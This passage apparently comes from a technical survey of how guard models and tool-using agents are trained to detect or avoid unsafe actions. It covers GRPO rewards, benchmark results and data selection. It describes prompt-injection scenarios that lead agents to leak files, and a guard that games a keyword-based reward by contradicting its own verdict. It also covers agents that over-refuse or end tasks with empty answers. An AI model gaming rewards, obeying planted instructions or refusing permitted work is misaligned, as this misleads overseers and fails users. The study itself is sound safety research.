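Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of a hundred tokens counting equally, because the developer can reward the verdict itself. The usual method is GRPO, which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Older methods train a second model to predict the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO drops this second model, which is typically as large as the first, and instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt.

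Huang and colleagues give Safiron a reward of 1 for a correct "harmless" verdict. A correct "harmful" verdict receives 1 if the risk type is also correct and 0.5 if the risk type is wrong. An incorrect verdict receives 0.

Suppose Safiron reads a plan that e-mails the shared folder to a stranger, and gives four answers. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.415, so the advantages are:

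| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, privacy violation | 1 | +0.375 | +0.90 |
| Harmful, privacy violation | 1 | +0.375 | +0.90 |
| Harmful, financial loss | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.30 |
| Harmless | 0 | −0.625 | −1.51 |

Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. The half-right answer becomes less likely only because other answers in its group scored higher. If the other three had all been "harmless", its advantage would have been +1.73. Training therefore pushes a guard that misses most harm first towards detecting it, and later towards classifying it correctly.

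Two limits keep each update small. Let ρ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the guard wrote the answer, and let *A* be the answer's advantage. GRPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) − β·KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a good answer has raised a token's probability from 50% to 60%, it gives no incentive to raise it further in that round. The KL term measures how far the guard has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Safiron's reference is the model after SFT.

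Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when the rewards in a group hardly vary, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Huang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per plan. If 31 are wrong and one is right, the right one gets an advantage of about +5.6. This is useful when the guard happens to produce a correct answer to a hard case, but harmful when the label is wrong, because the one answer that matches the wrong label gets the same large boost.

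### Should the explanation earn a reward?

Safiron's reward does not depend on its explanation. Huang and colleagues say one reason is cost, since another language model would have to grade every sampled answer. They also found that explanations improved anyway as the guard got better at naming the risk.

Scoring explanations by keyword overlap can reward a guard for contradicting its own verdict. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which trains a guard for chat requests, found that a guard could exploit such a score by calling a request harmful while arguing in its explanation that the request was harmless. The project therefore had a language model compare the whole answer with the reference and return a reward of 1 or 0.

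### What GRPO added to Safiron

Huang and colleagues trained Safiron with SFT on plans from AuraGen and then with GRPO. They also tried PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that, unlike GRPO, uses a second model to predict rewards. They tested Safiron on Pre-Exec Bench, which has 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

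| Training | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct risk type, among risky plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.6% | 93.9% | about 3% | 56.6% |
| SFT, then PPO | 95.1% | 96.9% | about 6% | 62.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 94.9% | 97.3% | about 7% | 64.6% |

The figure that Huang and colleagues call "harmful detection precision" is recall, because they compute it over only the truly harmful plans. Precision in the usual sense fell from about 95% after SFT to about 91% after GRPO.

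Reinforcement learning made the guard slightly less accurate overall, because it caught about 23 more risky plans but raised about 35 more false alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold could have had a similar effect, so this result is weak evidence of better judgement. The SFT version's recall also varied by about 2 points between runs, so part of the gain in recall is uncertain.

The improvement in naming risks is clearer. Safiron gave both the right verdict and the right risk type for about 53% of risky plans after SFT alone, and for about 63% after GRPO. The share of correct explanations also rose, from 50.8% to 57.0%, although the reward did not depend on them. Using PPO instead of GRPO still produced most of the gain in naming risks, so using reinforcement learning mattered more than choosing GRPO.

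SFT produced the more permissive guard in Safiron's case, but other teams saw the opposite. Zheng and colleagues found that StepGuard was much less accurate on safe examples than on unsafe ones after SFT, and *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reports that heavy SFT made its guard over-cautious. The direction of the error appears to depend on the data and the starting model, so developers have to measure it each time.

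### Could Safiron be detecting edits instead of harm?

The 95% accuracy on Pre-Exec Bench may overstate how well the guard detects danger, because the benchmark resembles the training data. Huang and colleagues made the benchmark's risky plans with the same four injection methods that AuraGen uses. In both sets, every risky plan is an altered version of a harmless one, and the harmless plans are unaltered. A guard could therefore score well by detecting signs of alteration, such as a sudden change of purpose in the middle of a plan, without having learned what makes the new steps dangerous.

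Several features of the benchmark make this less likely. Its scenarios and tools build on another group's benchmark. Eight language models wrote the plans, and often one model wrote the harmless version and another added the risk. People then removed implausible plans and near-duplicates. These steps should have removed the most obvious traces of editing, but the plans labeled risky are still the ones that were edited.

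The data filter trained on the benchmark reviewers' decisions probably had little effect on accuracy. Its only inputs were quality scores, and a version of Safiron trained with SFT on 4,000 unfiltered examples still reached 93.9%.

In a small case study, two people rewrote harmless plans by hand to make them harmful, for two systems in which several agents work together. Safiron was tested on 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans from each system. It classified more than 90% correctly with the help of an adapter, a second model that converts different log formats into a standard one. With so few plans, the margin of error for each system is about 6 points. This test is more independent because the harmful plans didn't come from a language model's injections, but it still compared edited plans with unedited ones from AuraGen.

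A tester could separate the two explanations by making harmless edits, such as changing "send the summary to the team" to "post the summary in the team's channel", and checking whether the guard flags them. If it often did, much of its accuracy on Pre-Exec Bench would come from detecting edits. There is already some reason for doubt, since Zheng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 53.5% for Safiron on R-Judge's finished records, a format it was not built for.

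### Reinforcement learning without SFT

Mou and colleagues skipped SFT. They trained TS-Guard with GRPO on the 2,193 training calls of TS-Bench, sampling 16 answers per call. Each answer contains three judgements:

- whether the user's request is harmful
- whether the proposed call is linked to an attack, such as a planted instruction
- whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe

The reward starts at 1 and drops by a third for each wrong judgement. In the folder example, the correct judgements for the e-mail are no, yes and unsafe.

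This reward teaches the guard to look for the cause of the danger, but it gives the final verdict no special weight. Suppose one answer correctly traces the e-mail to the planted line but calls the e-mail safe, while another blames the user, overlooks the planted line and calls the e-mail unsafe. The first scores 2/3 and the second 1/3, although only the second would have stopped the theft. If the other two answers in the group are perfect, the first gets an advantage of −0.30 and the second −1.51. Safiron and StepGuard avoid this by giving credit for the risk type only when the verdict is right.

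Mou and colleagues report that the three-part reward still worked better than a reward for the safety rating alone, consistently raising F1 and reducing false positives. Perhaps the conflict seldom arises because a correct analysis usually leads to a correct verdict.

They also compared SFT, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning alone generalized best to the test trajectories. They suggest this is because SFT made the model's answers too uniform. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.74 to 0.61 after SFT.

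Uniform answers would slow learning because a group with equal rewards provides no training signal. If a guard gives its preferred verdict 90% of the time, all 16 samples will agree in about 19% of groups. At 98%, they will agree in about 72%. A guard that strongly favors the wrong verdict after SFT may never produce the correct one for GRPO to reinforce.

This is one comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model, so it does not establish that SFT is generally a mistake. Reinforcement learning without SFT also needs a starting model that is sometimes right, which is easy when the choice is between safe and unsafe but much harder with a long list of risk types. On the current ATBench, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B identifies the correct failure mode in only 3% of unsafe trajectories. If its chance were 3% on every trajectory, about four in five groups of eight answers would contain no correct failure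 mode. SFT can teach the model the labels first, which may explain why most teams that want detailed diagnoses start with it.

Training raised TS-Guard's F1 on the TS-Bench test calls from 63.0% to 94.8% for ASB, from 80.2% to 90.2% for AgentHarm and from 50.5% to 86.2% for AgentDojo. Before training, the model caught 99% of the unsafe AgentDojo calls but also flagged about 78% of the safe ones, apparently because an injection anywhere in the history was enough to trigger a flag. After training, it caught 89% of the unsafe calls and flagged about 7% of the safe ones.

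The ASB result is less independent, because the guard model was trained on three of ASB's ten domains and tested on the other seven. Mou and colleagues compared the requests and tool descriptions numerically and found no near-copies, but this comparison would not show whether the attacks in all ten domains follow the same pattern.

These scores also count a call as detected when TS-Guard rates it "controversial". If only "unsafe" ratings count, its recall on AgentDojo drops from 89% to 53%. TS-Guard rated about 129 of the 352 unsafe calls "controversial", so an operator who blocked only calls rated "unsafe" would let those through.

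### Choosing the training examples

Huang and colleagues found that the mix of training examples mattered more than their number. Using four harmful plans for every harmless one, instead of one harmful plan for every three harmless ones, raised recall by 15 to 20 points and the rate of correct explanations by 10 to 15 points. Growing the set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples at a fixed ratio often added only 2 to 5 points.

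In a set of fixed size, changing the ratio also changes the number of harmful examples. A set of 4,000 has 1,000 harmful examples at the first ratio and 3,200 at the second. But this increase alone cannot explain the gain, because making the set five times larger increased the number of harmful examples by a larger factor and helped much less.

Part of the gain in recall probably comes from the guard flagging plans more readily. When four-fifths of the training plans are harmful, an ideal guard learns to flag a plan unless the evidence favours "harmless" by more than four to one. That threshold suits a benchmark in which 40% of plans are risky, but it would cause many false alarms in ordinary office work, where harmful plans are rare. The improvement in the guard's explanations is harder to attribute to this, because flagging more plans does not by itself help a guard explain them.

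The benefit levelled off when the ratio of harmless to harmful plans was between 1:4 and 1:6, and some scores slipped at 1:7 or 1:8. The team tested the two leading ratios, 1:4 and 1:5, in five runs each and chose 1:4. As far as the ablations show, that choice rests on Pre-Exec Bench scores, so the ratio is best read as a setting for that benchmark and not as a general rule.

The mix of easy and hard examples affects how well the reinforcement learning stage works. Huang and colleagues ran the SFT version of Safiron on its own training data and labeled the examples it got right as easy and the rest as hard. GRPO on the hard examples alone was unstable and gave poor results. Adding an equal number of easy examples helped substantially, but adding three easy examples for every hard one reduced the benefit of the hard ones.

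They attribute the instability to forgetting and to focusing too much on rare or noisy mistakes. Wrong labels could well be a large part of that noise. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and the guard disagrees with 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. Nearly half of the "hard" examples would then be mislabelled, and training on them alone would teach the guard to repeat those errors. Checking the hard examples by hand before GRPO would take little work and would show how many are mislabelled.

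### Cutting the training set to a thousand

*AgentDoG 1.5*, from May 2026, is much more selective about training data than the first version, which drew on a corpus of more than 100,000 synthetic trajectories. Version 1.5 generates a new pool covering 5,973 tools and tool servers, and keeps only about 1,000 examples for training.

The selection estimates how each example would change the guard, in four steps:

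1. Collect a small set of agent records, each with two possible answers. One identifies the risk and the other misses or misjudges it.
2. For each answer, compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Call the two gradients *g*⁺ and *g*⁻.
3. Average *w*(*g*⁺ − *g*⁻) over all the records to get a target direction, *d*. The weight *w* is larger when the model already leans towards the correct answer, so cases far beyond its ability count for less.
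4. Compute the gradient *g*(*z*) of each candidate training example *z*, and score the example by the dot product *g*(*z*)·*d*. Keep the highest scorers.

A high score means a small training step on *z* should make the correct answers more likely relative to the incorrect ones. The estimate describes only the first small step from a particular model, so it may become less accurate as training proceeds. If an example scores highly, a near-duplicate will too, even though it adds little.

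As described, the answer pairs all contrast recognizing a risk with missing it, and none contrasts a correct "safe" with a false alarm. Selecting examples based on these pairs could favour those that make the guard more suspicious.

The results do not show such an effect. The next table gives scores on the current ATBench, where about half the trajectories are unsafe. The false-positive rates are again calculated from accuracy and recall.

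| Guard | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | 55.7% | 64.0% | 88.9% | about 61% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8 billion | 48.6% | 60.3% | 68.6% | about 48% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 2 billion | 59.1% | 69.0% | 65.7% | about 28% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion | 45.9% | 72.4% | 80.3% | about 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 8 billion | 45.3% | 70.9% | 81.2% | about 39% |
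| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion, unified | 45.9% | 78.4% | 75.7% | about 19% |

Accuracy rose by 8 points between the two standard 4-billion-parameter versions because false alarms fell sharply, even though recall dropped by almost 9 points. On R-Judge, which has shorter records, accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.2%.

The selection method may not explain the drop in false alarms. *AgentDoG 1.5* also switched to a newer starting model, revised the risk categories, balanced the data more carefully and added reasoning by GPT-5.4 before each verdict. Any of these changes could have reduced false alarms. To isolate the effect of selection, a developer would train the same model on the selected thousand examples, on a random thousand and on the whole pool, then compare the results. The results do show that about 1,000 well-prepared examples are enough to train a guard at least as accurate as the first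 version.

### Rewarding several labels at once

Another version of AgentDoG 1.5 diagnoses unsafe trajectories by labeling the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. It is trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and its three labels expose a weakness in GRPO.

Suppose three of four sampled answers get only the failure mode right and the fourth gets only the harm right. If each correct label earns one point, all four answers score the same and every advantage is zero, even though the difference between the answers is useful.

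*AgentDoG 1.5* therefore uses the GDPO variant, which computes a separate advantage for each label before combining them. For the failure mode, the first three answers get +0.58 each and the fourth gets −1.73. For the harm, the signs are reversed. The published weights are 0.3 for the failure mode and 0.4 for the harm, so the fourth answer's combined advantage is +0.17 and each of the others gets −0.06. These values are then rescaled by normalizing across the batch. Training now pushes the guard to produce the rarer correct label more often, although this result depends on weights that the developers chose.

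The 4-billion-parameter diagnostic model correctly identifies the risk source in 75.2% of unsafe ATBench trajectories, the harm in 62.9% and the failure mode in 27.5%. The first AgentDoG scored 46.8%, 40.6% and 16.5%. Failure modes remain the hardest to identify, perhaps because the categories overlap. For example, if an agent pays the wrong person named Zhang Wei, a labeller could reasonably classify the error as flawed reasoning or as an unconfirmed action.

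The unified model in the table learned both the verdict and the diagnosis. *AgentDoG 1.5* suggests that diagnosing risks gives the model a useful intermediate step towards the verdict. Yet although this model gives the best verdicts in its family on ATBench, it identifies the risk source in only 24.1% of unsafe trajectories and the failure mode in 9.5%. If correct diagnoses explained its better verdicts, those figures should be higher. The diagnosis training may have helped in another way, such as by making the model examine each trajectory more closely before it answers.

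## How is an agent itself trained to avoid unsafe tool calls?

Training an agent works much like training a guard, except that the target answer is a safe next action or a refusal, not a verdict. In the folder example, the agent reads the history up to the point where it would e-mail the files to the stranger, and learns to take a safe action instead, such as moving notes.txt into a subfolder.

Such an example need not include a statement that the e-mail is dangerous, so an agent can learn to avoid a call without learning to recognize the danger. An agent may also recognize a danger and still act.

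### Recognizing a danger and avoiding it

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what nine models knew about risks and how they acted. They collected 328 ToolEmu trajectories in which an agent had done something risky and built three tests from each.

| Test | What the model receives | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action, with the question whether it is risky | Over 98% |
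| Identification | The full trajectory, with the same question | 78.2% |
| Execution | The trajectory up to the risky action, with the task of continuing | 13.3% |

The design somewhat exaggerates the gap. Every trajectory was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass the first two tests, while the third required the top safety score from an evaluator model. The models' judgement was still useful, however. GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test rose from 9.1% to 72.3% when a second copy of the model criticized each proposed action, working from an abstract summary of the situation. A safety prompt alone raised it to 53.6%. Stronger models did not have a smaller gap between identification and execution, but all nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so this may not hold for current agents.

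An example from Zhou and colleagues shows the same gap between acting and judging. A user asked GPT-4o to set the thermostat in a baby's room to 0 °C, and it did. When asked to judge that action, GPT-4o classified it as unsafe because of the risk of hypothermia. However, the judging prompt named physical health as a possible risk, a hint GPT-4o didn't have when it set the thermostat.

An agent can also avoid harm without recognizing it, which is easy to mistake for good judgement. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Command R 7B made unsafe calls on only 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of five models, because it seldom called tools at all. It called a tool on only 11% of those requests, and every one of these calls was unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers could test recognition directly by showing a trained agent both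 safe and unsafe records and asking it to judge whether each is safe.

Training on plain-text refusals can sometimes teach an agent to avoid unsafe tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models learned not to call a retrieval tool for harmful requests and still handled harmless ones. In other models, the training damaged tool use. Qwen2.5-7B repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single run. The larger projects all train on examples that involve tools.

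### AutoSafe: learning a corrected action

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on AutoSafe's dataset of more than 600 examples, each of which pairs the history before a mistake with a corrected action. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Their safety score, sec@*k*, is the share of scenarios in which the agent takes no unsafe action in *k* repeated attempts:

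sec@*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[all *k* attempts at scenario *i* are safe]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent that tries the folder task five times and e-mails the files in one of those attempts gets 0 for that scenario under sec@5. The table gives results on 50 scenarios derived from ToolEmu.

| Model | Untrained, sec@1 | Safety prompt, sec@1 | Reflection step, sec@1 | Trained, sec@1 | Trained, sec@5 |
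|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 28% | 44% | 58% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 26% | 46% | 64% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 36% | 26% | 74% | 68% |
| GLM-4-9B | 36% | 38% | 36% | 78% | 76% |

In the reflection step, the agent checks each action before executing it and reconsiders if the action looks unsafe. This helped the two Llama models substantially, had no effect on GLM and made Qwen worse. It also lowered GPT-4o's score from 34.7% to 26.0%, although Tang and colleagues got a large gain from a separate critic using the same model. The scenarios and scoring differ, but how a developer sets up the check may matter as much as the model's knowledge.

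The trained Llama 3.1 8B scores 58% on sec@1 and 54% on sec@5. This small drop means that the model handles some scenarios safely nearly every time and fails repeatedly on others. If it had a 58% chance of acting safely on every attempt at every scenario, its sec@5 would be about 7%.

With 50 scenarios, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The 38-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B could plausibly be from 20 to 56 points if the two measurements are independent. Training clearly changed the scores, but there are too few scenarios to tell whether GLM ended up safer than Qwen. A 4-point gain from the safety prompt is a difference of only two scenarios.

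A bigger concern is that the same GPT-4o evaluator approved the training actions and scored the tests. An agent could score higher by learning what this evaluator accepts, including its mistakes. People could check this by rating the trained and untrained agents' actions without knowing which agent produced them.

The scores before training are also a poor measure of ordinary use, because the test consists only of situations in which another model, Qwen-turbo, went wrong. Each scenario stops right after that error.

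Some of the safe actions are less useful than they look. Zhou and colleagues print five examples from the trained Llama 3.1 70B. In one, the user wants to pay an electricity bill and three payees have similar names. The untrained model pays the first one. The trained model writes in its private reasoning that it should confirm the payee, then ends the task with an empty answer, so the user never sees the question unless the interface displays the reasoning. Three of the five examples end with an empty answer. In the other two, the agent asks the user a question or checks for files it might overwrite.

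### ToolSafety and the failure of ToolAlign

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ToolSafety mixed with examples of ordinary tool use. They compared these agents with versions trained on ToolAlign, an older dataset from 2024.

The table shows how often each agent refused. In the first column, the user's request is harmful. In the other columns, the harm is in text that a tool returns at the step shown.

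| Model and safety data | Harmful request | Output, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ToolAlign | 82% | 33% | 16% | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama, ToolSafety | 95% | 93% | 71% | 72% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen, ToolAlign | 98% | 56% | 34% | 26% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen, ToolSafety | 100% | 82% | 99% | 94% | 93% | 100% |

Xie and colleagues attribute ToolAlign's collapse to multi-step tasks, but their comparison changes both the number of steps and the source of the harm. Their step 1 values match their results for harmful user requests, while the later steps use harmful tool outputs. Their separate test of single-step harmful outputs helps distinguish the two effects. For Qwen trained on ToolAlign, refusals fell by 42 points when the harm moved from the request to the output, and by another 22 points at step 2. For Llama, the drops were 49 and 17 points.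 Most of the failure therefore appeared before any steps were added, and the rest may partly reflect a change of test set. Training on ToolAlign seems mainly to have taught the models to refuse harmful user requests.

ToolSafety's high scores at later steps also don't establish that the agent can avoid an unsafe call in the middle of a task. The test gives the agent a ready-made trajectory that ends in harmful text and checks whether its final response refuses. ToolSafety's longer training examples also end in harmful text, so an agent could do well by learning this layout as a shortcut.

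AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful tasks, is a more independent test. When trained only on ordinary tool use, Llama refused 11% of the time and Qwen 18%. Safety training raised these rates to 76% and 87%. With a safety prompt but no safety training, they were only 38% and 28%.

The agents also avoided harm by failing at harmful tasks they had not refused. Xie and colleagues read the requests that the trained Llama had not refused and found that in 62% of cases it failed to extract the right information and pass it to the right tool. They suggest that harmful tasks were too rare in training for the model to learn to carry them out. A more capable agent might make fewer such mistakes, so this protection could disappear.

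The trained Llama was also less safe outside its training conditions. It refused 76% of AgentHarm requests in English, 72% in Chinese and French, 69% in German and 68% in Spanish. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 or 7 points, so the order of the languages is uncertain, but the other four rates were all below the English one. When a request counted as refused only if the agent refused on all 16 attempts, the rate fell from 76% to 68%, a difference of about 15 of the 176 requests.

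### AgentAlign: the same actions with different purposes

In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote harmful and harmless requests from the same 240 abstract sequences of actions, which weakened the link between particular tools and refusal. For example, a web search followed by sending a message can be used to commit fraud or to plan a birthday party. The training target is a working series of tool calls for harmless requests and a refusal written by Claude 3.5 Haiku for harmful ones. They also added borderline requests, such as legitimate security testing.

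ToolAlign mostly contains requests for information. AgentAlign adds tasks that change something, such as sending e-mails or downloading software. This brings the data closer to AgentHarm, on which the team measured these refusal rates:

| Model | Untrained | With a prompt to refuse harm | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 44.3% | 85.8% |
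| Functionary-Small-v3.2 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 88.6% |

After training, the refusal prompt raised Ministral's refusal rate from 79.5% to 88.6%. Without training, the prompt had almost no effect, which suggests that the model first had to learn that refusal applies to tool tasks.

However, AgentAlign trains the agent to judge the request, not each call. Zhang and colleagues define the problem as choosing "execute" or "refuse" based on the instruction and the available tools, without the history *H*ₜ. In the folder case, the agent should execute the request at first, but AgentAlign's training does not show it what to do when it later opens notes.txt. AgentHarm cannot reveal this gap because its harmful requests are harmful from the start.

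### MOSAIC: reinforcement learning with a choice to refuse

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models with a system called MOSAIC, using GRPO instead of supervised examples. At each step, the agent writes a plan and may write out a safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task.

For every task, the agent makes four attempts and a judge model compares each pair. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie. Suppose the judge ranks four attempts at the folder task clearly:

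| Attempt | Points | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies the folder and warns the user about the planted line | 3 | +1.34 |
| Tidies the folder and ignores the line | 2 | +0.45 |
| Refuses the whole task | 1 | −0.45 |
| E-mails the files | 0 | −1.34 |

A judge that only labelled attempts "appropriate" or "inappropriate" might give the first three the same reward. Comparing the attempts with each other still distinguishes them, although the agent also learns the judge's preferences. The full reward includes points for correct formatting and a penalty for long turns.

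The results depended on the starting model. The table shows how often each agent refused harmful AgentHarm tasks and how often attacks hidden in ASB's tool outputs succeeded.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 40% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 28% → 39% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 30% → 18% |

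Phi-4 became less safe on both measures. It had been refusing many harmless tasks, and training made it more willing to act. Small changes in the table mean little, because six more runs of Qwen2.5-7B with the same settings gave refusal rates from 75% to 94%. The other models had only one run each.

Removing the explicit safety check again shows that an agent can refuse fewer tasks and still avoid more attacks. Without the check, Qwen2.5-7B refused 28% of tasks containing an injection in a tool output, down from 61%, but the attacks succeeded only 24% of the time, down from 33%. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that a written check does not necessarily control the agent's next action. After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking almost stopped using the check and did its safety reasoning within its ordinary thinking.

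The MOSAIC paper also tested GPT-5 without training it. With no refusal tool, GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks, but its average score on them was 0.11 out of 1, compared with 0.68 on harmless ones. It was already avoiding most of the harm without a recorded refusal. Adding MOSAIC's instructions and refusal tool raised refusals to 91% and cut its score on the harmful tasks to 0.06. Stronger models may therefore need less training to refuse, but this test does not show how they would respond to such training.

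### Using a guard to train an agent

A guard model can also select training data for an agent or supply its reward. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes both uses with a Qwen3.5-4B agent.

To create data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pipeline inserted a risk into a harmless trajectory and had a model write a safe way to handle it, ideally while still finishing the user's task. The AgentDoG 1.5 guard checked 32,787 of these trajectories and kept 28,705. The developers added 50,000 examples of ordinary tool use.

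For reinforcement learning, the agent worked in small simulated environments. The simulator gave a utility score *U* for completing the task, and the guard gave a safety score *S*. The reward was *U* for ordinary tasks and *S* for malicious requests. For tasks with a prompt injection it was

*R* = 0.25*US* + 0.25*S* + 0.5*U*

| Training | AgentHarm tasks refused | ASB attack success rate | AgentDojo attack success rate |
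|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 90.4% | 10.5% |
| SFT, ordinary tool use only | 27.8% | 85.2% | 4.8% |
| SFT with unfiltered safety data | 62.5% | 34.7% | 0.5% |
| SFT with filtered safety data | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.1% | 65.0% | 4.6% |
| SFT with filtered data, then reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 46.8% | 2.8% |

Filtering removed only 12% of the trajectories, but it raised refusals by 12.5 points and lowered the attack success rate on ASB by 11 points. Unlike AutoSafe's evaluator, the guard did not also score these tests, so the gains are less likely to reflect the guard's own errors. The agent still learns to copy any unsafe action that the guard wrongly approves.

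Training on ordinary tool use, with no safety examples, more than halved the attack success rate on AgentDojo. But the agent completed less than half as many legitimate tasks as before, so it had probably become less able to carry out the attackers' tasks too.

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT slightly increased refusals of malicious requests, but it nearly doubled the attack success rate on ASB. The reward formula may explain part of this. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that tidies the folder and ignores the planted line gets 1, one that tidies the folder but also e-mails the files to the stranger gets 0.5, and one that refuses everything gets 0.25. When no attempt in a group is both safe and useful, training therefore favours leaking the files over refusing. The formula discourages needless refusals, but a developer who considers a leak worse than an unfinished task would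 need to give *S* more weight.

The developers also excluded attempts with malformed tool calls from the training loss, so that the agent couldn't earn safety rewards by producing calls that were harmless only because they didn't work.

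## Does the learned judgement carry over to new tools, risks and test sets?

Trained guards and agents keep most of their gains when only the tools or the types of risk are new. On test sets from other research groups, the gains are uneven, and some guards do worse than the untrained models they started from.

### New tools, same generator

Changing only the tools is the smallest step away from the training data. For the first release of ATBench, *AgentDoG* used a library of 2,292 tool definitions, none of which appears in the guards' training data. The pipeline, the list of risks and the way of planning a trajectory around a risk point all stayed the same. The three guards still reached 87% to 93% accuracy, 28 to 38 points above their starting models, so they must have learned more than the names of dangerous tools.

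A new tool can still do a familiar job, so a guard trained on hundreds of mail tools will probably recognize another one with an unfamiliar name. To measure this resemblance for StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues converted tool descriptions into vectors and compared them on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For every example in the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench, at least one training example had a tool list with a similarity of 0.80 or higher.

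StepGuard was then retrained without the 186 of its 3,000 SFT examples that contained a tool more than 0.90 similar to one in the test sets. Its average accuracy on four test sets rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so it did not depend on near-copies of the test tools. But many tools with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.90 remained, and the experiment provides little evidence about tools whose function is genuinely new.

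In the same experiment, removing 6% of the training examples changed accuracy on individual test sets by between −2.4 and +3.2 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise in such scores. A difference of two or three points between two guards is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### New risks, same generator

Zhou and colleagues left two of AutoSafe's ten types of harm out of the training data, then tested the trained agents on scenarios with only those two, generated the same way as the training data. The agents scored 28% higher than untrained ones, apparently in percentage points, and only 2.3% to 3.6% lower than agents trained on all ten types.

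The ten types of harm describe outcomes, such as financial loss or a privacy leak, and one good habit can prevent several of them. An agent that learns to ask which Zhang Wei the user means before sending money will probably also ask before sending Zhang Wei a medical file. Training that leaves out one type of harm can therefore still teach the habit that prevents it. The test was also probably too small to measure a gap of 3 points. If the types are evenly spread, two of them cover only about ten scenarios in each 50-scenario test set.

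Zheng and colleagues withheld causes of risk instead of outcomes. They trained one version of StepGuard on two of the eight risk sources (malicious user instructions and indirect prompt injection) and another on all eight. Both versions used SFT only and the same number of examples. The table shows each version's accuracy on two parts of ATBench.

| Training | The two sources | The other six sources |
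|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Two sources | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| All eight sources | 82.2% | 76.8% |

Nearly all of the gain on the six other sources came without any training on them. Adding them to the training data raised accuracy by 1.9 points on those six and by 5.9 points on the two original sources. The larger gain on the original two is odd because, in a training set of fixed size, the added sources must have displaced some of their examples. Perhaps the guard learned more from the variety than it would have from more examples of the same attacks, though each result comes from a single training run.

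ATBench also closely resembles StepGuard's training data. StepGen samples its tools and risk types in the same way as ATBench and uses the same risk categories. StepGuard's 71.2% on the current ATBench, the best score among the open-weight models that Zheng and colleagues tested, therefore partly reflects its familiarity with this kind of data. AgentDoG has a similar advantage on ATBench, but TS-Guard and Safiron do not.

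Withholding a category also can't show how a model handles a risk that nobody listed. In one test record, an agent finds some code and submits it as coursework under another person's identity. StepGuard rated the record safe. Its explanation cited the lack of prompt injection, data leakage and damage to systems, but did not mention the impersonation or cheating.

### Real commands and hand-edited plans

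For a test closer to practice, Zhou and colleagues had three people collect 50 terminal commands, try them on real systems, and pick out 32 use cases that carried a risk. These cases were therefore not limited to what GPT-4o could generate. The type of tool was not new, though, since AutoSafe's own scenarios include a terminal.

| Model | Safe before training | Safe after training |
|---|---|---|
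| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 32 (31.3%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 21 of 32 (65.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 of 32 (28.1%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 15 of 32 (46.9%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |

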